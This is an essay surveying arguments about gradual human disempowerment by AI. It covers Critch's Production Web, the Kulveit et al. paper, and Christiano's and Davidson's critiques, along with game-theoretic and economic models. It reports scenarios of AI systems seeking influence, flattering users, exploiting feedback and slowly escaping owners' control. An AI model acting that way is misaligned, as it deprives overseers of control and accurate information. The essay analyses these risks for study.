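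*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, moved the argument from war to everyday life. Christiano wanted to replace the popular image of a malicious machine that catches its makers off guard. In the first half of the essay, machine learning makes society far better at pursuing whatever it can measure. A system can learn by trial and error to win votes or reduce reported crime, because every attempt produces a number. There is no comparable number for whether voters understand an issue or whether the streets are really safer. A police force could therefore lower reported crime by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints.

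Each step would look like progress, and the early steps usually would be, as with the recommender system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. People might be slow to notice when the steps started doing harm, because systems that have learned to persuade would also affect what people believe about their own situation. Christiano called the result a slow-rolling catastrophe. The second half of the essay covers a different danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

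Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue than other goals. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that things therefore get worse only if this advantage is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. It concludes that the story is probably too unlikely to worry about, though it doesn't call any of its three objections decisive. Language models have probably made the advantage smaller for machine learning, since a user can now describe a goal in words instead of supplying a number. But developers still have to train and compare these models on something they can check.

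### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tries to describe what such stories have in common. The paper starts with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the walk is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend to leave the group.

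Critch expects any process this robust to have a control loop behind it, meaning an arrangement that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does. Competition between companies can be one. A company that automates more slowly than its rivals has higher costs and loses customers to them, so the market as a whole keeps automating. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats Critch's idea as essentially the same as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, though Critch thought they had paid too little attention to the loops that keep a bad structure in place.

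He advised against treating such a process as an agent and pointed out that many of these processes are good. Air traffic control, for example, stays safe even though its staff change with every shift.

His main example of a dangerous process is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies buy software that gives managers profitable advice, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another because they make deals faster than people can. They eventually replace their remaining workers, who receive generous pensions. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up farmland, clean water and finally oxygen, which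 machines don't need.

Critch tells this story four times and changes who does what.

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first, and firms trade in digital currencies that regulators cannot follow |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later |
| 1c | Banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract companies, and stricter ones follow or fall behind |
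| 1d | Software organisations that trade with one another win people over with free homes and food, and begin to cover the Earth with factories in the second year |

Critch retells the story in several versions to show that the ending doesn't depend on the details. Someone who finds version 1a unlikely because banks would adapt still has to address version 1c, and fixing one company or profession doesn't change the ending. Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could unfold.

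Several routes to the same result make it more likely than any single route would. If there were four independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happened would be about 34%. But Critch's versions aren't independent. Governments fall behind in all of them, and if the chance of that were 20%, no number of such versions could raise the total above 20%. The companies in the stories also pursue opaque objectives that came out of training, which leads critics to say these systems were misaligned all along.

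Critch offers two explanations of the catastrophe. The first is that many agents (companies, people and machines) each contributed to it, and none was mainly responsible. The second is that pressure to produce more gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. He says the two can both be correct, just as chemistry and biology can both correctly describe the human body. The first explanation suggests trying to give every agent a strong aversion to pushing people aside, while the second suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and replacing some competition with cooperation.

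Critch wants both, and the two-firm game shows why conscientious managers may not be enough. Even if every current manager were conscientious, new firms could enter the market with managers who weren't. A fine works on new firms too, but it needs an authority that all of them have to obey, and the countries in version 1c have no such authority. He leaves open how much competition is tolerable, and thinks the answer will differ between industries.

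Two shorter stories make the same point about war. In both, two countries deter each other with threats of annihilation, and each uses AI to detect an attack. In one version, a faulty system retaliates by itself. In the other, it misinforms human officers, who have orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions, and human involvement makes no difference because the officers have only the system's report to go on. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, as would ending the threats.

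### Why societies have served people so far

Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues turned these stories into a general argument in January 2025. Later that year they wrote a shorter version, *Position* (2025), for the machine-learning conference ICML, in a category for papers that argue for a view. The argument consists of six claims, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Ground for it |
|---|---|
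| 1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but not automatically | Argued from how they work today |
| 2. People keep them that way explicitly, for example by voting and buying, and implicitly, because these systems need human work and thought | Argued, though nobody has seen a society without the implicit part |
| 3. When the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken | Argued, on the assumption that AI outcompetes people at nearly everything |
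| 4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Argued from known failures |
| 5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse | Argued, without an estimate of how strongly |
| 6. If the systems drift together, people could permanently lose control and perhaps the means to survive | Assumes that nothing stops the process in time |

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its profile of the problem that societies also produce wars and pollution, but that people have on the whole become richer, more numerous and longer-lived. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks that existing systems often serve people terribly and can keep doing so because there is so much wealth to waste.

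The second claim is the paper's main contribution. When people talk about control, they usually mean explicit influence, such as voting against a government or no longer buying from a company. Implicit influence requires no such decision. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them. A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to obey. A company that treats its engineers badly loses them to a competitor.

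Kulveit and colleagues support the economic part of their argument with two figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so companies as a group have to make things that people want. About 60% of national income goes to human work (the labour share), and most people have to earn money before they can spend it. If companies stopped needing human work, many people would lose their influence as customers too, unless they had another source of income such as shares or state benefits.

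The paper draws a similar connection between taxes and representation in states. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Political scientists make much the same argument about countries with large oil revenues. Norway is a well-known exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens' taxes that helped create them, though nobody knows for how long.

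Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that taxes are so important. He recalls the 2012 row over Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. He thinks the paper understates a cruder form of leverage: rulers need people alive and working, and people can strike or revolt if rulers go too far. The many dictatorships in history show that rulers who depend on people can still abuse them badly, but only up to a limit. Machines that could work and fight would remove that limit.

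### Why people would hand over control

This argument applies only if companies and governments replace people with AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on them to do so. The first is competition. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI systems decide about investments and supplies, so it may lose business even if its decisions are equally good.

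The second comes from copying. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, but once a company has trained an AI system to do a job, it can run as many copies as its computers can support.

Regulation adds a third pressure, because laws and taxes for human workers are much older than those for AI. Suppose a worker asks for 100 and the employer owes another 20 in payroll tax. An AI system that does the same job for 110 will get it, even though it uses more resources than the worker would have cost without the tax. A government could remove this pressure by taxing the two alike.

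The fourth is anticipation. A student who expects AI to take over accounting in ten years has less reason to study it, and an employer has less reason to pay for the training. With fewer good accountants available, firms will turn to AI sooner than they otherwise would have. Such a forecast can partly make itself come true, even if the people who made it overestimated the technology.

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect that people will keep some work. Trading with someone who is worse at everything can still be worthwhile, because it frees the better worker for more valuable tasks. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, accepts this principle but thinks the cost of dealing with people could outweigh the gain. If a person adds 10 units an hour to a firm's output, but waiting for that person and checking the results reduces the machines'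 output by 12 units an hour, the firm does better without the person. The costs would depend on the job. People who work separately from the machines, such as gardeners or priests, would hardly slow them down.

Owners may not notice that they are losing control. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, the first company to use AI for trading makes money, and the first politician with an AI adviser wins elections. Their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI system, and the share price falls because the system had the better strategy. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The systems still obey every order, but the board now loses money whenever it goes against its system's advice.

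Mowshowitz thinks the argument needs a seventh assumption, that people will set up AI systems to act on their own because this is more efficient. He added it after the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper. Mowshowitz thought Cowen was assuming that people would own all AI systems and therefore control them. The seventh assumption is reasonable for work where speed matters, but less obvious where owners value making the choice themselves, as many people do with their homes or their children's schools.

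### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment: relative, in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of what happens, and absolute, in which they can no longer get what they need. The distinction applies to culture and the state as well as to the economy.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but most production serves other purposes | People can't pay for land, energy or food |
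| Culture | AI systems make and select most of what people read and watch, and people enjoy it | Ideas and habits that harm people spread, because the spread no longer depends on people doing well |
| State | Public services are good, but citizens have little say in them | The government neglects or suppresses citizens whose work and consent it doesn't need |

Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss. If the economy grew tenfold while people's income doubled, their share of it would fall to a fifth of what it had been, but growth and living standards, which governments watch closely, would both look excellent.

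Some people would accept this outcome. 80,000 Hours grants that a society managed by kind and competent AI systems could look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to machines it considered worthy. It worries that people could hand over control without meaning to, and in a way that few of them would endorse. Security is a second worry, because a person with a good pension and no say depends on others to keep paying it, so comfort in the relative case offers little protection against the absolute one.

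### How economy, culture and state weaken one another

At present people can often use one system to correct another. Voters can get laws passed against corporate pollution, and newspapers can expose government lies. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to respond to AI in the same way. If wages fall, for example, citizens will ask the state to make up the difference. That would shift the burden to the state, and people who used to have some leverage as workers would then depend on political decisions for their income, at a time when the state needs them less.

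The system can also resist the correction. Companies that profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on lobbying and winning over the public, and the resulting laws will let them replace more people. AI could also give governments more power to shape what citizens think, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

Mutual reinforcement does not have to end in total loss. Suppose automation directly costs people 10 out of 100 points of economic influence. Let *E* be the economic influence they lose in the end and *P* the political influence. Each political point lost costs them a further *b* economic points, and each economic point lost costs them *c* political points. Then

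*E* = 10 + *bP* and *P* = *cE*, so *E* = 10 / (1 − *bc*).

If *b* and *c* are both 0.5, the final economic loss is about 13 points, not much worse than 10. If both are 0.9, it is about 53. If both are 1 or more, the losses reinforce each other until nothing is left. The paper gives reasons why both numbers should be positive but doesn't estimate their size, which determines whether the result is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

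*c* could also be negative, if people who lose income organise and gain political influence. With *c* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.5, the final loss is 8 points instead of 10. Something like this happened in the United States in the 1930s, when mass unemployment helped bring about social security and stronger union rights. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that workers at the time could strike, and factories could not run without them.

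Under the sixth claim, the loss could also be permanent. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that once AI systems do almost everything, people have no other way to run things, and the systems could stop them from going back. He expected the systems not to want to go back. That expectation doesn't fit a world in which each system obeys its owner, because it gives the systems wishes of their own. The obstacles in that world are weaker but still serious. Nobody could quickly do without the systems that grow food and run hospitals, and a country that gave them up alone would fall behind the others.

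The word "gradual" may be misleading about the speed. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd, in summarising the paper, thought the process could take five to ten years. Mowshowitz himself thinks people might pass the point of no return even sooner. At that speed, a law that took four years to negotiate would come into force after much of the change had happened.

### The case in late 2026

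By late 2026 the argument had reached the general press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from 19 October 2026, opens with the AI assistants that technology companies were releasing almost daily, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. The researchers in the article say the time to prepare is now, and one calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Assistants are a sensible place to start, because an assistant that shops for its user takes over one of the ordinary ways in which people influence the economy. That influence remains if the assistant buys what the user would have bought, but if it settles for whatever the user doesn't complain about, sellers have less need to find out what people prefer.

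People who doubt that AI will seize power can hold this view too. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) considers a sudden takeover unlikely for now because AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable. Waymo's driverless taxis, by contrast, became reliable after the company started in Phoenix suburbs with new, grid-like roads and sunny weather, and used what it learned there to improve the cars. By June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

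Skorburg expects that most ways of making other AI systems reliable will involve rebuilding human work around them, and worries more about this than about a rebellion. A hospital, for instance, might reorganise its records and routines so that AI agents can handle them without mistakes. Doctors who wanted to work without the agents would then be working in a hospital that no longer suited them.

Supporters of the argument disagree about how likely the outcome is. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if people manage to align AI and avoid faster disasters. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain, and lists several reasons why others might not consider the problem pressing. One is that advanced AI, if it does what people want, will help them see the danger and deal with it.

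Such help could be very useful, particularly for drafting agreements and checking that everyone keeps them. Advice to a single owner is less useful. For example, ignorance was not the reason the managers of the two firms rushed their products.

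## The view that the danger lies in misaligned systems or in a few owners

When both firms in the two-firm game rushed their products, each still earned 2. Competition lowered their earnings by a point, but the owners still had their companies and the earnings. Some AI researchers raise a similar objection to stories of gradual disempowerment. They accept that rivalry can waste a great deal, but doubt that people could lose everything unless AI systems stopped serving their owners or a few owners kept the gains. If they are right, solving intent alignment and preventing a small group from seizing power would remove nearly all the danger.

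### What the automated chief executive decides

Paul Christiano raised this objection in 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where Andrew Critch had told the story of the Production Web. Christiano pointed out that a company whose machines all serve its shareholders can automate as fully as its rivals and trade in the same network. Competition forces it to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. He asked Critch which decisions an aligned chief executive makes while its company stops benefiting people. He was most puzzled by the story's ending, in which people run out of food and oxygen while the machines still get factories and electricity, because machines that served people would work just as hard to secure food.

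Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to find out what the owners want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board, worried about faster rivals, tells the chief executive to work without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to proceed anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards can't agree to stop, and competition law may make an agreement harder. Critch blamed the companies' failure to reach an agreement, since the chief executive had done what the board asked.

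Christiano thought this chief executive was plainly misaligned. It keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want, which is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating near-perfect alignment as perfect. If a system preserves 99.99% of what its owners want at each step, and the errors compound, almost nothing is left after a million steps. But a system that detected its own errors, or an owner who corrected it once a year, could stop the errors from compounding.

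For the cancelled meetings to end in disaster, Critch has to assume that the chief executive drifts so far from the owners' interests that they get almost nothing, and that nobody restores the meetings in time. Christiano also has to make a large assumption, that engineers can build a system that keeps serving its owners when nobody is checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current research will be enough as AI systems become more capable. It also reports early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they get, which in this case would include the board's approval.

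### Could obedient machines reach an agreement?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought aligned systems could also help with the bargaining, because a company whose AI system serves it well but cooperates badly could ask that system to design one that cooperates better. Systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executive wouldn't simply bring its board a draft agreement and then take it to the other companies, many of which would be looking for an agreement too.

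Critch feared that the machines would get good at making agreements about production before agreements about human values, because human values are harder to define. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve those values. In one, a group grows up that cares only about efficiency, and its companies pull ahead. The other culture then lets a similar group grow so that it can keep up, and each step is too small to make the leaders negotiate.

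Christiano asked why the efficient groups would cooperate with each other better than their countries do. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese rival for free would do worse than one that charged for it. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. This is possible, but such a deal would normally make both companies' owners richer, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

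The researcher Carl Shulman added that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than their own survival. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would race this century, giving up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Shulman's argument is strongest when the danger is sudden and deadly. He contrasted avoiding nuclear war, which governments have managed so far, with getting the timing of climate policy right.

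Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought Critch's story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed, which concedes a lot, because it means that good enough alignment would prevent the disaster in the story, though so would good enough coordination. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about where an extra researcher would do more good.

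*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) still defends the claim that alignment is not enough. It argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even an aligned collective can do harm once it meets human institutions and changing incentives. The two-firm game is a simple example of obedient systems together producing a bad outcome. It leaves Christiano's question open, because each owner loses one point out of three.

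### Davidson's critique of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, responded to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He liked its point about culture, which was that ideas that stopped people from working used to put whoever held them at a disadvantage, and that this restraint disappears once machines do the work. But every convincing version of the argument he could find either needed misaligned AI or ended with power in the hands of a few people.

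He could see how most citizens might lose their influence, but not how the few dozen people in charge of a small number of countries and AI companies would lose theirs. If alignment were solved, these leaders could ask a truthful superintelligent assistant where things were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Repetition can give both firms in the two-firm game a reason to take care. Suppose both take care until one of them rushes, and after that both rush for good. Rushing then gains a firm one extra point now but loses it one point in every later round. The expected loss is larger than the gain if the chance of another round is always above one half. This only works if each firm can see what the other did and a single round's lead doesn't decide the contest permanently. A race to build superintelligence might meet neither condition.

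Davidson granted that everyone could lose power even if alignment were solved, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gave no absolute figure and called his notes, written in a couple of days, very rough. If the more likely outcomes had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance, which is still high for a permanent loss of control. He also thought much of the work could wait, because a gradual problem would become easier to understand as it developed and AI could help solve it. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took the opposite view, that the best chances to avoid the worst cases might all come within five years.

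If a few people held power, that would be little comfort to everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system pursues the goals of whoever it serves, even if that person is thoughtless or malicious. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that a small elite could gain control over the world's main political and economic decisions through gradual changes as well as through a coup. Davidson agrees that elites could end up with nearly everything simply by leaving markets and culture alone. For most people, his forecast is therefore close to the one he criticises, and the two differ over whether any humans would still be in charge.

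### Can AI stay slightly misaligned?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. He doubts this state would last, because he expects people to have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. Systems aligned enough to help would make their successors better aligned, while any that sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

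Suppose each generation of AI systems builds the next. If each generation removes half of the remaining error, ten generations cut it to about a thousandth. If each generation instead adds a tenth, the error doubles roughly every seven generations. The error stays about the same only if progress and new difficulties nearly cancel out. Davidson admits that they might, because alignment could get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and their work more complex.

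Safety work could also take so long that companies skip it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked through a hypothetical race between two AI companies. One cares only about the power of its AI systems, while the other wants its people to stay in control. The second company is equally likely to start at any point from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, it wins almost half the time, because its AI can compete just as hard while leaving people in control. Otherwise, it spends a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. Even if that work succeeds, the company wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. Its overall chance of winning therefore falls to one in six.

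Greenblatt would call that a failure of alignment. The model also includes only a one-time loss of size for the careful company. If safety makes a company 10% smaller than its rival and has no further effect, the company stays at 90% of the rival's size. If it falls another 10% behind every year, it is at 35% of the rival's size after ten years. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Davidson that he expected extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, so companies might know how to align their systems and still not do it.

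### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI systems for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they give users a little of what those users want and spend more than 99% of the resources on things no human values. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI ought to replace humanity. They prefer assistants that play down the problem, and companies gradually stop selling the candid ones.

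The people in charge fail to coordinate because there are hundreds of them, and many think the others have done unforgivable things. Agreements are also hard to check, because one country's AI can't verify that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, and no country will open these to a foreign system it hasn't already inspected. Nobody dies in this scenario, so the leaders have weaker selfish reasons to stop it.

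Davidson's story relies on misaligned systems, so he wrote another version in which alignment is solved. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Governments want flattery too, so nobody gets a warning. A minority with honest AI holds less than 1% of the world's wealth and loses the vote on how to use the rest. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions. Employees at AI companies would also want honest AI for themselves.

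### Aligned with a person or with an institution

An assistant that flatters its user gives the user what they ask for and the seller what it wants, but works against the user's longer-term interests. Whether such an assistant counts as aligned depends on the definition. In a reply to Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit said that by "aligned" he meant that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without being egregiously bad. Davidson answered that if AI were aligned even to this degree, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

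Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the American state as an institution, its officials could end up merely approving what the systems had decided. If they served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson wondered why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

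Kulveit doubts that people at the top control their institutions even now, and gives the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. The tax authority still collects in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how the money is used. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. That looks more like an open takeover than a gradual loss. It supports Davidson's point that rulers notice when someone is taking their power, but the case of Charles I shows that noticing may not be enough to stop it.

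Honest advice might not save modern leaders either. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent failures of coordination, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Another said that a well-informed person might accept a bargain to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over. If enough people accepted, others would have to accept too in order to keep up. Davidson replied that such a person could hand over to an AI that represented their interests. His answer works if the person cares what happens after the hundred years.

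### Is handing over decisions a loss?

Davidson also rejects the assumption that people lose something whenever AI makes decisions for them. Davidson argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If well-aligned AI would decide better, it could be a grave mistake for humans to keep making the decisions, much as it would be to let a ten-year-old make important ones. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and would accept human disempowerment if a better and smarter system took over.

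Others count handing decisions to AI as a harm in itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists delegating key decisions to AI as a risk because people may feel powerless, lose the ability to shape their lives or let their minds weaken. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people let an AI choose their dinner, partner and vote, and calls them "happy slaves". On this view, someone who no longer chooses their own goals has lost something even if every choice turns out well. Davidson's comparison with a child can support this view, since parents let ten-year-olds make some bad decisions so that they learn to make better ones.

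David Duvenaud gave a more practical reason for keeping control in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. People who remain in control can decide later to leave the future to other beings. If they lose control first, competition may produce a future that nobody would have chosen. Wiblin objected that such a future could still be good if some things are valuable regardless of what humans think, or if the preferences of conscious machines count. Duvenaud, who believes that human minds determine what is good, thought it very unlikely that people would lose everything and still get a future they would endorse.

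Duvenaud's argument applies mainly to handovers that people can't reverse. Using an AI system that hands a decision back whenever its owner asks is more like hiring a good lawyer, and Davidson makes a strong case for it. A country that can no longer run its power stations without AI has given up much more control, even if the AI would obey an order to stop.

### The factual questions

Better evidence could settle much of the remaining disagreement, because it concerns how AI systems and institutions will behave.

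| Question | Answer if alignment is nearly enough | Answer if a separate danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it cost to keep AI aligned? | A delay or expense that companies pay once | A cost that returns with every new system |
| What happens to small errors in alignment? | AI systems find and correct them | They persist and add up |
| Will leaders hear about the danger in time? | Yes, because they will want honest AI | Often not, because flattery sells better |
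| Do the people formally in charge direct their institutions? | Largely | Much less than it seems |
| Does AI help rivals to reach agreements? | Yes, by proposing and checking them | Not reliably |

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* considers the last question decisive and is unsure of the answer. If countries in an arms race all had superhuman diplomats, the diplomats might find a settlement that humans had missed. They might instead race to make binding threats first, or refuse to sign a deal because they saw so many ways it could go wrong.

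## The view that competition keeps AI systems in line

In accounts of gradual disempowerment, competition pushes people aside, but economists have long had reasons to expect it to protect them. Customers can go to another seller, workers can leave a bad employer, and anyone who wastes resources has to pay for them. Several recent models test whether these protections would still work if AI systems with aims of their own did the selling, ruling or working.

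### Knowledge that no planner has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that the main problem of an economy is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. He was responding to Oskar Lange, who had defended a form of socialism. Experts might know the science best, but an economy also depends on facts about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily and are lost when officials combine them into statistics.

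Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less of it and look for substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek compared manufacturers to an engineer watching a few dials. He admitted that their adjustments are never perfect, but was impressed that they go in the right direction at all.

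A superintelligence might have enough computing power to plan an economy, but it would still have to collect the facts. Hayek thought that others could use much of this local knowledge only if the people who had it made the decisions or actively cooperated. That gives people some leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit influence, but only as long as they are the ones who have the knowledge. If AI agents run the warehouses and book the ships, they will have it instead, and prices will coordinate them just as well. Prices also direct tin to whoever pays most for it, whether or not the buyer is a person.

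### Rival advisers

People who ask an AI system for advice often can't tell whether the answer serves them or the company that built it. Collina, Goel and colleagues show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026) that competition between providers can solve this problem even if none of them is aligned with the user.

One of their examples is a doctor who gets advice from AI systems built by drug companies. Suppose two companies each make one drug. Each company values the patient's health, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. The average of the two companies' values is then the patient's health plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor picks. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change their order, so the average of the two companies' biased values ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

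In general, the condition is that some mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every *a* and *y*.

Here *u* is the user's utility from taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the utilities of the *k* providers. The weights *w* are non-negative and add up to one, *c* is a constant, and *ε* is the largest error. In the drug example both weights are one half, *c* is −0.15 and *ε* is zero.

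The guarantee applies to any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own system. The user then does at least as well as with one perfectly aligned provider, minus 2*ε*. To see why, suppose the doctor is getting bad advice and would gain if one company switched to the advice an aligned provider would give. When *ε* is zero, the doctor's gain is a weighted average of what the companies would gain from the switch, so at least one company would gain too and would already have switched. When *ε* isn't zero, the weighted average can be off by up to *ε* both before and after the switch, for a total of up to 2*ε*.

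The proof requires the result to be the same whichever provider switches. This holds if an aligned provider could tell the user which action is best, or if the user tries all the systems and then uses only the best one. The user does not need to know the weights.

The guarantee is weaker when providers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The average bonus is 0.15 for either drug but zero for no drug, and no choice of weights removes this gap. The smallest possible *ε* is now 0.075, so the doctor could end up 0.15 worse off than with an aligned adviser. Competition therefore protects better against prescribing the wrong brand than against prescribing a drug needlessly. It would also do little to prevent flattery if every provider earned more by flattering its users.

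Hearing from both sides isn't enough either, as a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues shows. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor prefers convictions, the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, and each plans as if the judge would hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents evidence that fits all the innocent and half the guilty equally well, which leaves just enough doubt for the judge to acquit them. A third of the verdicts are then wrong, as many as if the judge had convicted everyone. If each lawyer took the other into account, the theorem would guarantee correct verdicts.

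Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that providers fix their systems in advance and find an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. It also assumes that the user understands how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from its output. The analysis covers only one user, or many who all want the same thing.

The experiments mostly test whether a good mix exists. In one, 100 AI raters, made by rewording a single prompt, judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The target was the judgments of a language model playing an ordinary person, and the best weighted mix of raters had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average scores, the best mix had about 75% less. Mixes of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model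 did. These results are encouraging, but errors from rewording a prompt are fairly likely to cancel out, whereas companies that all want to sell something are biased in the same direction.

### Rulers whose subjects can leave

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the logic of competition to a much more dangerous case, a superintelligence that cares nothing for people, is too strong for any government to punish, and wants the zinc that people produce. But it has equally strong rivals nearby, and people can move part of their production to a rival's territory.

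If the superintelligence takes everything, it gets *S* now and only *s* in each later period, because people have left. If it takes just enough that they stay, it gets *T* in every period. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a payoff one period later, as a fraction of the same payoff today. Restraint pays if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, with *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, *δ* has to be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

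People in this model are far from in charge. The superintelligence never trades with them fairly, because it always gains more by taking a moderate amount. They avoid catastrophe only in the sense that a heavily taxed farmer does. They lose the option to leave if the superintelligences collude or if one of them dominates. Thompson argues that even a single ruler would tax people rather than take everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much. The worst outcome therefore requires an impatient superintelligence that people can neither punish nor leave.

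This depends on people being productive in a way that machines aren't. If the superintelligence could run the zinc mines itself and earn 5 in every period after driving people out, it would do better by taking everything, both now and later, however patient it was. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence has better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. That may be true, but as Duvenaud points out, dealing with people can cost more than their work is worth. Thompson also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient superintelligence not to pollute, but it isn't clear why it would accept payment from people whose property it could take.

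### An AI agent with two aims

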